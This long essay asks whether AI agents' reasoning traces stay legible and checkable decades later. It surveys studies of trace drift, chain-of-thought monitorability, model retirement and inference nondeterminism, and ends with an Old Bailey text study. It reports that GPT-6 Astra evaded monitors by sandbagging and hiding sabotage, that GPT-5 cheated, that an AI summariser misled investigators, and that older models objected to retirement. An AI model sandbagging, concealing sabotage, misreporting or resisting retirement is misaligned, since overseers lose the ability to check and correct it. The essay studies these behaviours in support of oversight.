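One regular user of R1 disputed Jose's results for the model. This user, who accessed it through the same online service, usually found its traces quite readable, even when they were long and the task was hard. Jose replied, and the argument continued.

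### What weaker models can do with a trace

A trace can be in perfect English and still leave out steps that its writer didn't need. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this by giving traces to weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance test. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer opening portions of each trace and recorded whether they reached the correct answer. A trace scores higher the more often the small models succeed, averaged over all the portions.

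The table shows six of the 12 models. Rank 1 is best in the last two columns.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Across the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, more accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker readers, but the correlation was −0.39 and there were plenty of exceptions. Their summary, that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest, is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, but it ranked first.

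Trace length explains only part of the ranking. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716, yet the ranking stayed much the same after the researchers adjusted for length. They also checked whether the small models were simply copying an answer that appeared early in the trace, and removing the portions where this could happen changed the ranking little.

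The most useful traces for another reader may therefore be ones that an engineer would want to shorten. The agency pays for every token, so it would have a reason to shorten them, and they would end up like the log entry itself, which leaves out context that was available when it was written. A reviewer in 2050 might use a far more capable model to fill in the gaps, but that model would supply its own reasoning. Even if it gave a sound argument for refusing the claim, that would not be evidence that `elig-4` followed the same argument in 2035.

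### Thirty training runs and their private habits

Sullivan and Koller tested drift directly by training small models. They started with three models that had learned only to predict text, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model on school math word problems with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each combination five times from different random starting points, for 30 runs in total.

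Three outside models then read part of each trace, from the first tenth up to the first nine tenths, and guessed the final answer without seeing the question. If a trace shows that Sarah spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, for example, a reader can guess 16 before the end. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer from the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong.

In a second test, the readers were the other four runs from the same base and the same kind of training. The table compares RLVR with supervised training, and a negative score means that readers followed the RLVR traces less well. The sizes of the scores are useful only for rough comparison.

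| Readers and versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best version of each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sibling readers, best version of each run | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Sibling readers, versions of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and their traces became harder to read. Qwen's traces did not, but it could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. This fits Sullivan and Koller's idea that new tasks cause drift, but the comparison includes only three models, and Qwen differed from the other two in other ways as well.

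The traces that drifted are still grammatical English. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to wash a dog and gives a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that the dog itself cost $100, then correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. A Gemma model gave Lily 100 friends and added 20 to get 120, the correct total for both. Someone who had only that trace would think Lily had 100 friends and have no reason to doubt it.

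`elig-4` could develop a similar habit, such as writing "address wrong" whenever `lantern` returned anything except a match, including when the database was down. The reviewer would read the phrase in its ordinary sense and think it answered the question that `04` left open.

### Why a successor may not understand its predecessor

By 2050 the agency might ask `elig-9` what `elig-4` meant, but a shared name and developer would be poor grounds for trusting its interpretation. The Llama runs in the sibling test had the same base model, training problems and reward, and differed only in their random starting points. Even so, the runs trained with RLVR followed each other's traces less well than the supervised ones did. `elig-9` would probably differ from `elig-4` in its base model and training data as well.

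Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. That is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is that RLVR made the traces vaguer for every reader. Llama's siblings were at a smaller disadvantage than the outside readers, so they may even have shared some habits, although this comparison is rough because the two groups differ in ability. Either way, being closely related to the model that wrote the traces did not remove the disadvantage.

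These were also very small models, and a successor in 2050 should interpret traces much better than a one-billion-parameter Llama. It might use thousands of old traces to work out how `elig-4` used a phrase. The agency would have to keep those traces together with records that establish what happened, such as the database's log of its failures. Otherwise `elig-9` could produce a fluent paraphrase that nobody could check.

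### Whether better answers require unreadable traces

Sullivan and Koller also prove a theorem from which they conclude that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. The theorem depends on how they measure drift, so it may not show that limiting unreadable wording limits reward. If it did, an agency that wanted the most accurate agent would have to give up on readable traces.

For a question x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that human language gives to trace z followed by answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability for the same pair. The drift is the average over questions of

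Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of traces and answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large when the model hardly ever produces something that people do produce. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A model earns the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, so the best possible model gives every other answer a probability of 0.
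2. People sometimes give those other answers, so P is above 0 for them.
3. The sum then includes division by 0, and the best model's drift is infinite.
4. Take the best model within any finite limit on drift. Mixing in a little of the perfect model raises its reward, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

None of these steps involves the wording of the trace. Suppose people get a certain kind of problem right 80% of the time, whatever they write on the way. A model copies the way they write exactly but makes fewer mistakes in its final answers. Its drift, by this measure, would be:

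| How often the model is wrong | Drift |
|---|---|
| 20%, like people | 0 |
| 1% | 0.43 |
| Once in a million | 2.26 |
| Once in a trillion | 5.03 |
| Never | Infinite |

The drift grows without limit, although a person could read every trace as easily as before. A second model might write exactly as people do half the time and write gibberish the other half. Its drift could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so by this measure it would be closer to human language than the readable model that errs once in a million.

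Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that on problems too hard for people, a human-like trace would usually lead to a wrong answer, so if a model writes such a trace and then answers correctly, the trace's meaning must have changed. This worry is fair, and the trace about Lily's friends is a small example. But a model could also write clear, correct arguments of a kind that people write only occasionally. Such a model would be ideal for writing an archive's traces, even though its drift would be infinite if it never made a mistake.

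So the theorem doesn't establish that accurate models must be hard to read. The evidence on whether legibility reduces performance in practice is mixed. DeepSeek's language penalty lowered performance, while the Claude models in Jose's test did well with legible traces. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

### Findings of high legibility in 2025

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found much less illegible text than Jose did. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had an AI judge rate traces from five models on difficult problems. The judge gave each trace 0 to 4 points for legibility and 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum score for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash,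 and average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, which is hard to reconcile with the chemistry trace. The two studies used different questions and scales, and the DeepMind judge rated only traces that had led to correct answers. That filter alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since Jose found almost no link between legibility and success, at least in QwQ. A five-level scale may also hide short patches of nonsense, because a trace with a few unintelligible phrases still gets 3 points out of 4.

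Emmons and colleagues tested their judge by damaging good traces, for instance by encoding them or replacing words with nonsense, and its scores fell as they should. When a different judge scored Qwen3 235B's traces, the model's legibility score dropped to 93.6%. The judge was told to imagine an ordinary person reading without help, but a language model may not know what such a person finds difficult. A judge given the same instructions in 2050 would have to imagine an ordinary person of 2050.

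OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test. OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the property that it catches by the share of cases without it that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

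Most of the leading models were fairly monitorable. A monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found no material decline in monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, though it noted that two runs are little evidence about much larger ones.

Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the writer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French under a monitor that knows no French. The agency's monitor in 2035 and a reader in 2050 could likewise differ in which traces they can understand.

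### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI as calling the decrease "substantial" and reports that it held across most output lengths.

This decline has more to do with missing information than with strange wording. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition, under which a trace is less monitorable if it contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes concealed sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that its findings came largely from such adversarial tests, and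 that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

For a later reviewer, omission is worse than odd wording, because a trace with a missing reason can still read smoothly.

Future models could write down even less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes a model's internal calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more work between one written word and the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts feared other companies would extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. An agent built on such an extended design in 2035 might leave the agency very little written reasoning to store.

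### Legibility and faithfulness

A trace that everyone can read may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Legibility therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which is how closely the trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

Suppose `elig-4` wrote, "The address could not be confirmed, so I will refuse." This may not be the real reason, even though the sentence is clear. Its system prompt might have included an instruction to refuse all claims above a certain sum during the backlog, so it might have refused this one whatever `lantern` returned. The agency could test this by running the claim again with a confirmed address. If the agent still refused, the unconfirmed address was not the reason, or at least not a necessary one.

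OpenAI's intervention tests follow the same logic. Researchers make one change to a model's input, such as adding a hint, and see whether its behaviour changes. They then check whether a monitor can find the hint's influence in the trace.

Sullivan and Koller ran a related check on their own small models. They gave a model the same question again, replaced its trace with one of similar length from a different question, and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. For the Qwen runs trained with RLVR, it fell by more than 0.8 on average, so those models depended on what they had written. But a model can depend on a trace that doesn't describe its reasoning truthfully. The model that falsely wrote that Lily had 100 friends may still have used that line to reach its answer.

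Emmons and colleagues make a good case that traces are most informative on hard problems, where the model can't succeed without writing out its reasoning. On an easy problem, a trace may be a justification the model adds after it has in effect settled on an answer. Many benefit claims are probably easy in this sense. The traces for the agency's simplest refusals could therefore be the least trustworthy, even though they are the easiest to read.

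Imperfect traces can still be useful. *Progress Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. A reviewer may also find nonsense alongside plain confessions. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from METR's evaluation of the same model that includes the line "Ear illusions".

Researchers can measure legibility from stored text at any time, but they need a working model to test faithfulness by changing the inputs. The agency may no longer have `elig-4` in 2050, so in 2035 it should run some of its claims through the model with altered facts and store the results with the traces.

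### Asking a model what it meant

People can also question the model while it is running. OpenAI found that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, and let the monitor read the trace the model wrote while answering. Seeing only the answer helped less. These results are preliminary, but an agency can limit the expense by using the method only in doubtful cases.

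A model's explanation of its own words deserves some suspicion. One user asked a model about the word "marinade" in its trace. The model replied that the word was its shorthand for a requirement that the solution must include, and that it sometimes used the word in another sense. The user could not tell whether the model had made this definition up, particularly since they had asked in a different conversation. The agency could test such a definition by checking whether it fits the word's use in other traces.

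Outside investigators have already had to read traces without being able to question the model that wrote most of them. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. According to details quoted by readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI had shut off access to the main model, and there was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6. METR estimated the cost at about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices.

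In one case, the AI reader's account left out how serious the recorded behaviour was, and the investigators called it substantially misleading. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no specific evidence that either had slanted its account on purpose. They were able to correct the account because they had the original transcript, so the agency should keep its traces even if it also stores summaries.

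### A test with readers decades apart

The current kind of reasoning model is too new for any study to have tested readers decades after a model wrote its trace. The agency could begin such a test in 2035. It might choose 200 refusals in which `lantern` returned `04` and use the database's own records to establish what happened in each. If `lantern` had found a wrong address in 100 of them and received no reply in the other 100, readers would have to use the traces to tell which refusals were which.

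OpenAI's scoring method would suit this. If staff in 2035 identified 90 of the failed lookups and 90 of the wrong addresses, they would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If readers in 2050 identified 70 and 90, they would score 0.63. The agency could then look for the cause by varying what it gave them:

- Some readers would get only the trace, some would also get the log entry, and some would get the rules, code lists and a glossary too. The differences would show how much each kind of interpretive context helped.
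- Some would be people who had never worked at the agency, and others would be successor models.
- All would also read notes that human staff wrote in 2035 about similar claims. If readers had more trouble with the old traces but not with the old notes, the model's own language would be a likelier cause than changes in English or in office life.

Every reader should also report how confident they are, because a drop in scores between 2035 and 2050 would be more worrying if readers were confident in their mistakes than if they knew they were guessing.

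Researchers can start testing this before 2035, using the 84,396 traces that Roytburg and colleagues have released. The traces deal with mathematics, science and logic puzzles whose correct answers shouldn't change. Giving the same traces to new readers every five years would show how well each generation could follow the language of these early models. The results would be less informative about housing claims, where a later reader also has to know what the office meant by "declined".

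## What remains when a model is retired

A reviewer has to run `elig-4` to find out whether it would have refused the housing claim with a confirmed address, but developers withdraw models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. If a company launched `elig-4` in January 2035 and kept it available for a similar time, the agency would lose access to it in early 2036.

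A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers. The developer may still have its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that software uses to compute the model's answers.

### What Anthropic promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same commitment for models used significantly inside the company from then on. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that it will try to preserve them even if the company closes.

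A version of Claude adapted for one benefits agency might not qualify, because Anthropic would not have released it publicly or used it internally.

Anthropic chose to preserve the weights of retired models because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, because retirement takes away models that users value and prevents researchers from comparing old models with new ones, and because the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. These reasons had little to do with reviewing old decisions.

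The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store the transcript with the company's analysis. The questions cover the model's development and use, and its preferences about future models. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard procedure and published a support page. Such an interview is unlikely to help with claim HS-2207731, because the interviewer would know nothing about the agency's rules or backlog.

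Anthropic did not promise that anyone outside the company could use the stored weights, but it has since made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept the model available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and makes no similar commitment for others. Anthropic retired seven more models between February and November 2026. According to its *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, though the company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

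### Retirement at other companies

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's policy on retiring models covers notice and replacements but doesn't mention the weights. But Sam Altman posted in 2025 that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights on a "special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. A developer asked in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, whether the company would also keep GPT-4o.

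| Developer | Notice before shutdown | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | None, except for Opus 3 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised versions, possibly two weeks for previews | Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
| Google | Earliest possible shutdown dates, then an exact date | None |
| Developers of open-weight models | Their own services may close | Anyone with a copy can run it |

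OpenAI's minimum notice periods have an exception for safety and legal compliance. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. So the date a model was removed from an app doesn't show when a business stopped using it.

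Google describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", which means users can no longer access them but doesn't show whether Google deletes the weights. Google also announced "automatic routing" for its Gemini 2.5 models on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed. If this means another model can answer requests for an old one, a log that records only the requested name may identify the wrong model.

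Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the easiest to keep. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that no single company can switch them off once people have copies. But people make thousands of altered versions, including compressed ones that run on a laptop and can give different answers. An agency that used an open-weight model should therefore keep its own copy and record the hash of the exact file.

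### What the agency still has

After the developer withdraws the model, the agency has whatever it saved: the prompts, the replies, the tool calls with their results, and the model's name. Its contract may affect which of these it has. In November 2026, Anthropic changed its data policy for its Mythos and Fable models so that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

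Anything the agency stored only with the developer can disappear separately from the model. OpenAI let customers save prompts on its servers and call them by an identifier, but scheduled that feature to end on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. If a log gave only the identifier, a reader would then be unable to use it to retrieve the prompt. Fine-tuned models, which customers adapt with further training, shut down with the models they were built on.

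The agency may never have received the full reasoning trace. A developer can return the trace, a summary, or an encrypted block that only the developer can read. In 2025 DeepSeek returned the full trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally returned summaries for their newest reasoning models and could also supply encrypted data. The customer's software sent this data back with its next request so that the model could continue from its earlier reasoning. Hiding the trace makes it harder for a rival to train a model on it.

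A summary may omit the line that the reviewer needs. An encrypted block contains more, but the agency has no key to decrypt it, and the retired model no longer accepts requests. A successor model might accept the block, but that wouldn't let anyone at the agency read it. The agency should keep the block anyway, because a court could later order the developer to decrypt it. The developer could do so only if it had kept the key, which the agency could require in its contract.

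### What it takes to run an old decision again

Suppose that the developer agrees in 2050 to revive `elig-4` for a reviewer. The weights are only one of the things they would need.

| Component | Who probably has it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered pieces | The developer | The model receives the wrong numbers |
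| Inference software, which runs the model | The developer | Calculations may differ or fail |
| Compatible chips | Perhaps nobody | Engineers must adapt the software |
| System prompt and settings | The agency and the developer | The model follows different instructions |
| Tool descriptions and returned data | The agency | The model decides on different facts |

Logged token IDs cannot be decoded without the model's tokenizer, just as a flight recorder's data cannot be decoded without its data layout. The tokenizer is a small file, so there is little excuse for losing it.

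The reviewer does not need a working copy of `lantern` to repeat the original decision. The software can intercept the model's call and return the stored `04`. But if the model sends `lantern` a different query this time, the log will have no response to return. This can also happen when the reviewer changes the claim, because a new address may lead to a new lookup.

The developer may also have run the model with its own instructions or safety filters. If it restores the weights without them, the reviewer will be testing a slightly different system from the one the agency used.

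### Why the same request can get different answers

Even a perfect set of components may not reproduce the original text. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

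In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why a model can give different replies to the same request. Its researchers sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

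Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A forum post about the study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer doesn't keep enough digits to store the 0.1 as part of such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

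Many engineers had blamed chips that do calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. But the operations in a typical run of a language model rarely depend on which calculation finishes first, according to the passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the study. The main cause is the number of other people using the server:

1. The server collects waiting requests into a batch and processes them together.
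2. The software divides up its additions differently for batches of different sizes.
3. The order of addition changes, and so do the last digits of some scores.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may now win.
5. The model builds the rest of its reply on that token.

The researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies matched. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test that the ordinary version finished in 26. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells AI tools for editing code, reports a smaller slowdown of about 34%. The method makes results repeatable on one installation, but different chips or software could still add the numbers in a different order.

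Customers also can't always choose temperature zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its developer interface, and some of its recent models already accepted only the default value.

A different text from the revived model doesn't prove that the agency falsified its log. A reviewer can learn very little from one rerun. If the model refuses the claim in 990 of 1,000 runs, the original refusal was probably not an accident of timing. If it refuses in 520, the claimant may have lost because of how busy the server was at the time, which would be a good reason to reopen the case.

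### What a revived model can and cannot explain

A working model lets the reviewer ask questions that nobody at the agency thought of in 2035. The reviewer can change one fact at a time and count the refusals. Suppose that other entries show `00` to be the code for a matching address, and that the runs come out like this:

| Version of the claim | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97 |
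| `lantern` returns `00` in place of `04` | 95 |
| Instruction about the backlog removed from the system prompt | 22 |

From these invented figures, the reviewer would learn that the instruction about the backlog mattered and the address hardly did, even if the 2035 trace mentioned only the address.

The reviewer could also use `elig-4` to work out what the terms in its logs meant, for instance by giving it a hundred new claims in which `lantern` returned `04` and observing what it does. If it tries the lookup again, it is treating the code as a fault, whereas if it tells the claimant that the address is wrong, it is treating the code as a finding. This shows how `elig-4` used the code, although the engineers may have meant something else by it.

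Asking the model why it refused the claim is much less useful. Handling a claim doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the revived `elig-4` would have no memory of 11 February 2035. It would read the log entry and write a new explanation, as any other model could. A retired official might misremember the case, but would be recalling something they took part in.

Models can be wrong even about what they have just done. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1, rather than the one it had used.

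Anthropic acknowledges that the context of a retirement interview can bias a model's answers, as can the model's confidence that the interview is genuine. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models object to being retired much more than newer ones do, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can't assume that two models would describe the same event in the same way.

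Once the agency receives a retirement notice, it has until the shutdown to run altered claims itself. Anthropic's minimum notice would give it 60 days, which is enough if staff have already chosen the claims and the changes to try.

### Public archives of AI systems

A company will keep a retired model's weights only as long as it is willing and able to. Creditors might sell the weights after a bankruptcy, and a company sued over its model has an interest in limiting who can test it. A public archive could serve claimants, courts and historians without depending on the developer's goodwill.

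A simpler option is to publish the weights. *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, urged the company to do this for Gemini 2.5 when it shut the models down, under a licence limited to research and preservation. Publication would produce many copies at no cost to an archive, but nobody could withdraw them later. A licence wouldn't stop a criminal from removing the model's safeguards. This matters most for models like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. The danger from old cyber skills should shrink as people repair the flaws a model can exploit, but instructions for making a pathogen may remain dangerous for much longer.

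Storing a retired model costs much less than keeping it available for use. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running it takes many expensive chips, and Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Readers of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* disagreed about whether restarting old models occasionally would be much cheaper than running them full-time. One expected it to have most of the same costs. Another thought that a monthly run would need negligible computing power, unless the old software was hard to install. An archive would have to restart its models occasionally anyway to check that they still worked.

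Companies also have trade secrets to protect, because a rival with the weights could use a model without paying to develop it. Models can reproduce personal details from their training data, so even an archive with no commercial rivals would need to control what its models output.

A closed archive would meet most of these objections. It would hold the weights on computers with no outside connection, and approved reviewers would submit claims and receive only the replies. Staff would check the claims and replies for attempts to extract dangerous or private information. The developer could ask for a delay before a new model became available for testing, but it shouldn't be able to veto a court's request.

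Such an archive could preserve `elig-4` perfectly and still be unable to repeat the refusal of February 2035, because the system prompt, the claimant's file and the data from `lantern` would have to come from the agency.

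## Inferring an era's values from Old Bailey trials

People rarely write down the values that make a decision seem acceptable, so later readers usually have to infer them from what people did. *The civilizing process in London's Old Bailey* (Klingenstein, Hitchcock and DeDeo, 2014) used about 150 years of criminal trials to trace a change in how the English dealt with violence. The trial records are unusually rich evidence, but they still leave a lot of room for disagreement about what people valued.

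### Turning trials into word counts

The Old Bailey is London's central criminal court. Printers published reports of its trials, known as the *Proceedings*, from 1674 to 1913, and historians have since put them online. They contain about 127 million words and cover 197,745 trials (Hitchcock and Turkel 2016, *The Old Bailey Proceedings, 1674-1913*). The shortest report is eight words long and the longest more than 155,000. Klingenstein and colleagues used the reports from 1760 onwards, which cover roughly 100,000 cases.

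They divided the trials into violent and non-violent ones according to the charge in the indictment. They then grouped the words of the testimony into sets of synonyms, based on Roget's Thesaurus, so that "hit" and "strike" counted as the same. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013), a companion paper on the statistics, reprints the report of a violent case from September 1820. The indictment accused John Long of cutting George North's face with a sharp instrument, intending to kill or seriously injure him. A woman who lived in the same lane testified, and the report gives the distance between the two men as about half a yard. The grouping reduces such a report to the number of words in each set, such as those about blows, houses or distance, and these counts don't show who struck whom.

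Grouping words by meaning prevents a change in vocabulary from looking like a change of subject, because "hit" and "strike" add to the same count. But a thesaurus groups words by their meanings at one date, and over 150 years some words will have drifted from one group towards another.

To compare the two kinds of trial, the researchers used a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be the share of words in violent trials that belong to set i, let qᵢ be the share in non-violent trials, and let mᵢ be the average of the two. The divergence is then

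½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where each sum runs over all the sets. Suppose there were only two sets, words about injury and words about property, with these invented shares:

| | Injury words in violent trials | Injury words in non-violent trials | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 50% | 40% | 0.007 bits |
| Late period | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |

In the late period, mᵢ is 0.5 for both sets. The sum for the violent trials is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278. The non-violent trials have 0.8 and 0.2 swapped, so their sum and the average are also 0.278.

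If someone tosses a coin to choose a violent or a non-violent trial, you start with one bit of uncertainty about which kind it is. Learning which set a randomly picked word from that trial belongs to removes, on average, 0.278 bits of that uncertainty in the late period and almost none in the early period. The score would be 0 if the two kinds of trial had identical shares of each set, and 1 if they had no sets in common. Real scores should be much lower than 0.278, since most testimony is about ordinary things like times and places, but a small difference per word adds up over a whole trial.

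### How violent trials became a separate kind

Klingenstein and colleagues found that in the late eighteenth century, the language of trials for violent crimes was in practice indistinguishable from that of trials for non-violent ones. From around 1800, the difference between them grew steadily. DeDeo calls this growth almost linear in *When Theft Was Worse Than Murder* (2014), an essay for general readers in Nautilus.

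In DeDeo's example, a witness in a theft trial around 1780 might mention in passing that the thief had beaten or even stabbed the victim. By the early twentieth century, talk of violence was concentrated in trials for assault and murder. DeDeo infers that people had become less tolerant of violence and that the state had become more concerned with enforcing the new norm. The study links this to what historians call the civilizing process, the idea that people learned more self-restraint as the state took control of violence.

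The numbers describe how people talked about violence in court, or at least how printers reported it, not how much violence there was. The University of Sussex press release *Historians become scientists to reveal the real reason for a decline* (2014) blurs this distinction by claiming to explain a decline in violent crime. Big Think's *Is Humanity Getting Less Violent?* (2014) cites the study beside the philosopher John Gray's argument that rich societies have exported their conflicts elsewhere. If Gray is right, a court could grow more shocked by violence at home while its country caused as much as ever abroad.

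### Other reasons for the divergence

Historians who specialise in the *Proceedings* are more cautious about them than DeDeo, who describes them as a more or less exact record of what people said in court. According to Digital Panopticon's *Old Bailey Proceedings*, the reports are nearly always accurate in what they include, but they are not transcripts and they leave out a great deal. Shoemaker (2008), in *The Old Bailey Proceedings and the Representation of Crime and Criminal Justice*, notes that the poet Richard Savage's murder trial in 1727 lasted eight hours, yet the printed report has 2,447 words, which a person could read aloud in well under an hour. Shoemaker also quotes the legal historian John Langbein, who found that even in the 1780s, when the reports were most detailed, they omitted most of what people said at most trials.

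These omissions affect the measurement. If a reporter short of space cuts the beating from a theft trial, the share of injury words falls just as it would if the witness had never mentioned it. Reporting rules also changed during the years the study covers. In 1778 the City of London began to require a "true, fair, and perfect narrative" of every trial, and the reports quickly became much longer. From 1787 they consistently left out witness statements in rape and sodomy cases. Between October 1792 and December 1793 the City suppressed reports of acquittals because it feared that defendants were gaining an advantage.

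Hitchcock, who worked on both papers, helped to document some of the weaknesses in the study's source. Suppressing acquittals for 15 months can't explain a trend that lasted a century, but it happened shortly before the trend seems to begin, which makes the starting date less certain. The permanent rule about sexual evidence would have changed the vocabulary of the reports once, but would not by itself have made the two kinds of trial keep growing more different.

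Changes in court procedure are a more serious rival explanation. London Lives' *The Criminal Trial* explains that lawyers were rare at these trials until late in the eighteenth century. A victim who told the story unprompted would include the beating, but a lawyer questioning the same victim about a stolen watch might ask only about the watch, because the beating had no bearing on the charge. The growing use of lawyers could therefore produce the pattern in DeDeo's example even if people's tolerance of beatings had not changed.

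New laws also introduced terms specific to violence. An Act of 1803 had made it a capital crime to stab or cut someone with the intentions alleged in John Long's indictment, so lawyers had reason to question witnesses in more detail about weapons and wounds.

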